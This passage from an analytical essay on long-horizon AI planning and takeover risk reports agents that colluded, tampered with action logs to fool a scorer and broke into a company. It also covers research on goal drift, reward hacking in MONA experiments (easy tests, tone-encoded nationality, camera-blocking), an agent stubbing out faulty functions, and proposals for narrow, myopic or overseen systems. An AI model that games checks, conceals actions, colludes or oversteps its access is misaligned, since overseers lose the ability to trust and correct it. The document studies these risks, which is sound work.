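Some agents did act to achieve things that would happen after their own runs ended. A few that were close to finishing scheduled automatic messages, to be sent after they stopped, explaining to the others how the scoring worked. They knew they would gain nothing, and one reasoned that "it would be altruistic". Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

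This generosity had limits. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and they told at least one that it had no score to lose. The agent that first proposed the automatic messages backed out of a more ambitious version. It estimated that the risk to its own task was more than 10 per cent and that the trick would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so the agents may have been collaborating out of habit where it wasn't appropriate.

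Even so, cooperation weakens the argument from short runs. Keeping each training run short limits how far ahead any one agent has learned to look, but an agent that stops after three days can leave its notes to another, as the first organiser did. A group can therefore keep a project going for longer than any one agent works on it.

At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent made small false entries as tests. Wherever METR found a stated reason, it was to trick the automated scorer, not people. Still, the agents were practising concealment without anybody asking them to, and commercial demand seemed unlikely to produce that skill.

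According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Those that joined did so because they thought the research would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a forum page about METR's report, quotes an agent that judged another's activity to be malicious and refused to take part. At least one agent acted differently from most of the others, which fits poorly with the idea that they were all secretly pursuing the same long-term goal.

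This evidence has serious gaps. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so it may have made them look better intentioned or better coordinated than they were. The investigators couldn't question the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Soares's second claim, that a system may come to want something its developers never trained it to want, depends on the answers to those questions.

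### Inconsistent errors

A different line of research suggests that models become less consistent on long tasks, which would make them poor at pursuing any secret goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in early 2026, Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, had models attempt the same problems many times. They divided the models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They then defined

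incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make mostly biased errors and have an incoherence near zero, while one that failed in a different way each time would have an incoherence near one.

They found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy problems, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than small models, and sometimes less. The researchers suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

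Critics objected that this measure doesn't capture what people mean by a coherent agent. A simple example with two systems shows why:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 3 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Total squared error | 10 | 2 |
| Incoherence | 10% | 50% |

The two systems are equally erratic. System B counts as five times as incoherent only because its consistent mistakes are smaller, and it is clearly more capable. A rise in incoherence can therefore mean that a model has improved.

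Most of the problems in the study also had known answers, such as exam questions and coding tasks. Inconsistent answers to such problems don't imply inconsistent goals. A student might give a different wrong answer to a hard physics question each day and still want to be a doctor the whole time. Hägele and colleagues also found that incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a problem, whereas deliberately giving models more room to reason made them slightly more coherent. This suggests that models reason for longer when they are stuck, so long reasoning may be more a symptom of trouble than a cause.

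Incoherence in single models is weak evidence that large groups of them would be harmless. The Hugging Face agents built their whole effort on a false belief about the scorer, crashed their own machines, overwrote one another's work and at least once impersonated each other by accident. They still broke into a company within four days of meeting. Random errors are also the easiest kind for a group to correct, and voting corrected them in the million-step puzzle.

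### Goal drift

An agent could also start with one aim and gradually shift to another, which researchers call goal drift. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for this by having language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. They gave each model an explicit goal, then put it under growing pressure to pursue a different one. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the run, which has more influence as the record gets longer.

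That model is now old, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models mostly resisted the same kind of pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. Agents that work from one another's notes, as they did in the ExploitGym runs, could pick up new aims this way.

Drift would make it harder for one agent to carry out a plan over months, which gives people some protection. But it can also cause the behaviour that people worry about. An agent given a task and a list of restrictions may lose track of either. If it loses track of the task, it achieves nothing. If it loses track of only the restrictions, it becomes more like OpenAI's long-running model. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix the first problem, because customers notice when work doesn't get done. They have some reason to fix the second,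 but a customer who receives finished work may never learn how the agent did it.

### What would reveal a longer-term goal

An agent persisting at an assigned task and one following a long-range plan for power can act alike for a few days, since both may collect passwords and get round restrictions. They should act differently when the task changes. Researchers could cancel an agent's task halfway through and see whether it gives up the access it has gained. They could also offer it access that is no use for its task, which an agent pursuing only the task would have no reason to take.

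METR has asked developers to log incidents like the one at Hugging Face and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, this would include tracing how those motives arose from training and from the conditions in which the agents worked. The simplest test would have been to tell the Hugging Face agents that the exercise was over and see whether they handed back what they had taken, but most of them stopped running before anybody could do that.

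## Whether useful planning can be kept short, narrow or divided

As long as nobody can reliably tell what a long-running agent would do with more time and access, developers could try to get the same work from systems that lack part of what a takeover needs. They could build planners skilled in only one field, train agents to optimize only for the next step, or divide a long plan among several systems and the people who supervise them. But customers may also want the part these systems lack.

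### Narrow systems

Carlsmith considers building planners whose skills are as specialised as possible. He thinks a system excellent at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Its behaviour should also be easier to predict and correct, because it could do less.

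Specialised products also often work better. The best standalone torches and cameras are better than the ones in a phone because their makers had only one job to optimise for. But most people carry the phone, and Carlsmith expects general AI systems to have the same kind of appeal. One assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. A factory with specialised robots may have to replace them whenever it changes its product. Some jobs also provide too little data to learn from directly. There are not a million examples of good railway systems, for instance, so a developer may have to train a model broadly and specialise it later.

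The shortage of data seems the most serious of these obstacles, because specialising a general model may not make it narrow. If a drug company adapts a frontier language model for chemistry, the model probably retains most of what it learned about finance, politics and computer security. The company can withhold tools and train the model to decline other work. But frontier models seem to have a general planning procedure, so the model would be narrow mainly in how people used it. A model trained only on chemistry would be much narrower, but it would lack the broad knowledge that makes current models useful.

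Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can limit a system's task without limiting what it knows, and that a translation system may translate better if it knows a lot about the world. This is a good reason to think that a knowledgeable translator need not be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the translator would be unable to plan if somebody gave it a different task.

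A narrow system can also be dangerous within its own field. Carlsmith points out that a system skilled at hacking could copy itself widely, and that one skilled at science could design a new virus. If it lacked strategic skill, such a system might do terrible damage but not gain lasting control. Specialisation therefore protects more against takeover than against catastrophe in general.

### Short-sighted systems

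A myopic system chooses its actions only for their near-term results. Carlsmith thinks this could help prevent a takeover because gaining power and then using it takes time. A myopic system would also have little reason to sacrifice anything now for a later benefit, for example by behaving well for months so that people would deploy it. It might even give up power more readily after using it.

How short a planning horizon needs to be depends on what the system can do in that time. A day may be plenty for a very capable system. Carlsmith also mentions that a system might manipulate its own measure of time, for example by stopping and starting an internal clock.

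He has two doubts about relying on myopia. People have long-term goals, such as running factories and managing research, and will probably want AI systems to pursue them. Developers may also be unable to make a system myopic, since training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce longer-term goals by default. But he adds that myopia is a fairly simple property, so it may be easier to produce and check for than most others.

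The first doubt is less serious than it seems, because an agent can care about a much shorter period than its project lasts, as the chemist in the drug programme does. A myopic system could even write the programme's ten-year plan if it were scored on a competent judge's opinion of the plan today, though someone else would then have to care about the distant future.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

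Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA, or "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, doubts that training on short runs would make a takeover worthwhile to a model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that scores badly now can still be worthwhile if it raises later scores. The agent can learn to plan this way, but it can also learn to cheat over several steps, by using an early action to spoil the measurement of a later one.

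MONA breaks the connection between steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The overseer can be a person or a model trained to predict a person's judgement.
3. The agent receives the immediate reward for the action plus the overseer's approval.
4. Training adjusts the agent to maximise that total for each action separately and ignores the rewards for later steps.

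Suppose a head cook marks everything a trainee does as he does it. The trainee learns to start the stock early in the morning because the head cook knows that dinner depends on it and gives him a good mark. He never learns a trick that works only because the diners can't taste the difference, unless the head cook approves of it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its future states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present step. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now.

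### What the MONA experiments found

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were very easy to pass.

Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, but the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. An ordinary agent's total reward is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so it learns to write easy ones. A MONA agent gets 0.9 for the tests either way, so training does not favor easy ones.

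The real agents behaved much like this. The ordinary agent earned a high reward, but its code did badly on good tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at the task for training to improve it much. They think this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

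In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it rarely set off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but was more critical of the same finances when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". The MONA agent got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the label did not affect its decisions.

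Pressure from the monitor probably didn't cause the agent to hide the information. The researchers once reversed the penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it.

In the last experiment, an agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes in. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent that optimised one step at a time did the job properly, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Developers with an inaccurate overseer may therefore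 have to allow more lookahead, which gives the agent more opportunity to cheat.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way won't learn even a very good strategy if the overseer can't see its value. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think better monitoring should be tried first.

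Giving up strategies too elaborate for people to follow may hurt performance less in business than in Go, if Barak and Edelman are right that such strategies bring little extra benefit. MONA agents could also exceed human ability, because people can often recognise good plans they couldn't have produced. But accurate approval could be expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the hardest judgements might take a prediction market or a whole research project.

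The overseer also has to avoid judging by results. In the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to influence that copy. Companies usually want to reward whatever worked, so they might find this restriction hard to follow.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognised the expected tests and printed the right answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it, and a very capable agent might need very small steps.

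These experiments are encouraging, but both language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about whether approval could guide an agent through a month of work. MONA also removes only one incentive to form harmful plans. A model that can already plan keeps that ability, and it may have acquired aims from other training. MONA might make commercial planners safer, but it would not stop developers from giving AI the ability to plan.

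### Dividing the work among services

Drexler proposed a more thorough alternative, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Many systems would each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, in place of one general agent. Some would develop new services. Together, the systems could do anything a general agent could, and Drexler saw no compelling reason to build the agent as well.

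He thought real design work already divides naturally into such tasks. One service can propose a plan, another can look for faults in it, and a third can predict people's objections. People then choose among the results. The Bun port, with its separate writers and reviewers, worked a little like this.

Carlsmith describes how the same approach could replace a company's chief executive:

- One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
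- Another generates plans that the first predicts will do well.
- Another predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical.
- Another breaks the plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

None of the four is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they make and carry out long-term plans to do so. Carlsmith therefore counts the combination as a planner with strategic awareness. In his 2025 essay, he says breaking an agent into parts may make it safer, but that his analysis of when AI systems would seek power still applies to the whole.

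This seems right, and it means that the argument's conclusion can still be true if the planner is divided. A company that bought all four services would have a long-horizon planner, whatever the seller called it. Dividing the planner is still useful because it lets people inspect the process and intervene between steps. They can read a plan before the fourth system assigns any work, replace the system that checks the law, or do its job themselves.

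Reading what the parts send each other helps only if the reader can see everything that matters in it. In the loan experiment, the rewritten application looked harmless, but its tone revealed the applicant's nationality. The risk is greatest when developers train the parts together on the final result, because training then rewards any hidden signal that improves that result. Training each part on its own task, as Drexler recommends, removes much of that incentive.

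The parts might also cooperate in ways nobody intended. Drexler expected such collusion to be fragile and easy to disrupt, especially among diverse, competing systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are evidence that developers can't assume this, although nearly all of them ran on the same model and so lacked the diversity he relied on.

A bigger weakness is that nothing in the proposal stops anyone from assembling a general agent. Drexler acknowledged that comprehensive services could build one on request, but he hoped that by then people would have excellent AI advice and security systems to protect them. Even if general agents added little to the economy, someone might pay a lot for one that made money without supervision.

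### An adviser or a chief executive

Barak and Edelman divide the work between AI and people. They imagine two ways for a company to use AI in strategic decisions:

| | AI adviser | AI chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Simulated results of possible decisions, and suggestions | A complete long-term strategy |
| Who decides | People | The AI |
| How people can judge it | By whether each decision should improve something they can measure, such as market share | Only by following the strategy to the end |

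The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could understand why. The chief executive's strategy could be more like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because every possible reply has a good answer. Nobody could explain it briefly, so the directors would have to trust it, which Barak and Edelman doubt sensible boards would do.

They are probably right that few boards would accept a strategy they couldn't understand. But an AI chief executive could make the same sort of decisions as a good human one and explain them clearly, while being cheaper and available at all hours. Boards already let human chief executives make most decisions without approval, so they might do the same for an AI system with a good record.

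An adviser also needs most of a chief executive's planning ability. To recommend the best of ten strategies, it has to predict where each would lead and compare the outcomes. It can be very valuable for the company to withhold authority from the model, but the model still has the ability, and somebody could later give it more authority.

If developers reward an adviser whenever its client does well, it has a reason to manipulate the client into choosing the option it favours. Drexler suggests optimising for good results given the action the client takes, which removes the reward for influencing the choice. He also recommends offering several options with their expected costs, benefits and risks. But he accepts that competition may favour systems whose advice is attractive for the wrong reasons, since clients may prefer an adviser that flatters them.

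### Taking the useful parts out of a planner

Barak and Edelman also claim that it may be possible to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system. If so, people could train such a system, keep the useful modules and discard the rest. They cite the chess program Stockfish, which borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and now beats programs trained the way AlphaZero was.

Stockfish is weak support for this because its developers borrowed ideas, whereas Barak and Edelman's claim is about taking modules out of a trained network. Stockfish also searches many moves ahead, so the borrowing didn't replace a planner with a system that doesn't plan.

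Their other reason, that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, is more convincing. Quantum mechanics took a long history of scientific discovery to reach, yet undergraduates can now learn it. A long-range planner might likewise discover a useful design or theory that people could check and use without the planner. This would work for a drug or a proof, but less well for running a company, where new problems keep arising and last year's strategy may no longer help.

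Drexler describes a more ambitious way to reuse powerful systems that people don't trust. Developers would go back to an earlier, safer version and have diverse systems compete to design the smallest "learning kernel", a program that can learn a wide range of tasks. Since facts take up space, a very small kernel would contain almost no history, geography or chemistry, so it would have little basis for a plan against people. Developers could then train it on whatever they wanted it to know.

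This might remove a dangerous aim that depended on knowledge of the world. It would not remove the ability to learn to plan, which takes little space if planning is a general procedure. Drexler's list of tasks for the kernel includes strategic planning. If developers then trained the kernel on data from the internet, as they do with language models, much of the strategic knowledge would return.

### Rules that single out planning

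Some proposals would make the limits compulsory. Cohen and colleagues propose a ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and mandatory reporting. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and choose the one it expects to serve a goal best over a long period.

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that learns to maximise its reward has a strong reason to take control of that reward if people might withhold it. Giving a very capable agent a real opportunity to do so in a test would be dangerous, but in a safe test the agent might recognise that it is being tested and behave well. They therefore want rules that apply before such an agent exists.

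That reasoning is strong for agents much more capable than people, but a ban would be hard to define. It would cover Carlsmith's four-part chief executive if regulators assessed the system as a whole, but perhaps not if they assessed each part separately. A MONA agent maximises today's approval, so a developer could argue that it isn't a long-term planner, even if it carries on a project for a year. A definition based on what developers designed a model to do might not cover a language model that acquired planning ability by accident.

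Regulators would also have to decide how much capability to allow. METR's time horizons are an obvious measure to use, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If the legal limit were 24 hours, nobody could say with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

*Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. These would be easier to observe than planning, since a regulator could inspect records of how long an agent ran between human decisions. Such regulation would also give companies a reason to keep people involved. But the length of an autonomous run is a poor measure of planning, because a simple ordering program can run a shop for months and an agent might plan a serious crime in an hour.

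Existing frameworks are much less strict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. The April 2025 version lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category. The term means roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack. Unlike the tracked categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy has no defined capability levels that require safeguards, so progress in it does not trigger safeguards by itself.

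The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security that lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities developers should consider when they look for serious risks. It also requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. Signing is voluntary, and the code sets no limit on planning.

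Neither document is meant to keep long-range planning out of commercial AI, which is understandable because companies sell agents largely on the length of the tasks they can do alone. As a result, the limits proposed by Carlsmith, Drexler and others currently depend mostly on developers and their customers choosing them.

### The cost of keeping people in the loop

Human approval is the limit customers are most likely to drop, because it takes time. Suppose an agent does a job in 100 steps of 6 minutes each, and a person spends 10 minutes checking each step. The agent works for 10 hours and the person for nearly 17, so the job takes almost 27 hours. A model ten times faster would cut the total only to about 18 hours with the checks in place, but to one hour without them.

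The pressure to remove people therefore grows as the agents improve. Carlsmith expects this pressure, and adds that an approval step may make no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does. A person who approves 100 steps a day without reading them slows the job down and doesn't make it much safer.

Drexler calls the arguments for giving up strategic control "surprisingly weak". He accepts that some tactical situations need faster responses than people can give, but thinks people can choose the overall strategy at their own pace from a set of excellent options. In the example, a manager who checked only the five most important decisions would add 50 minutes to the hour the fast agent takes. The company would keep most of the speed, and the manager would have time to think about each one.

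This is a good answer for most businesses, where delaying a strategic decision by an hour rarely matters. It works less well when rivals are trading shares or fighting a war. It also requires somebody to identify the five decisions in advance. In the Bun port, Claude's choice to replace faulty functions with empty ones was a small step in a routine job, and Sumner noticed it because he was watching. If the agent chooses which decisions to refer to a manager, the manager may never see the most important ones.

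Rules that apply to everyone would reduce the pressure, because no company would lose customers by keeping its checks. Drexler points to medical research, where ethics, law and institutional rules already require human oversight. Drug companies compete fiercely even though they must wait for approval before they test a drug on people. Regulators can usually find out whether a clinical trial took place, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether a manager understood the plan she approved.
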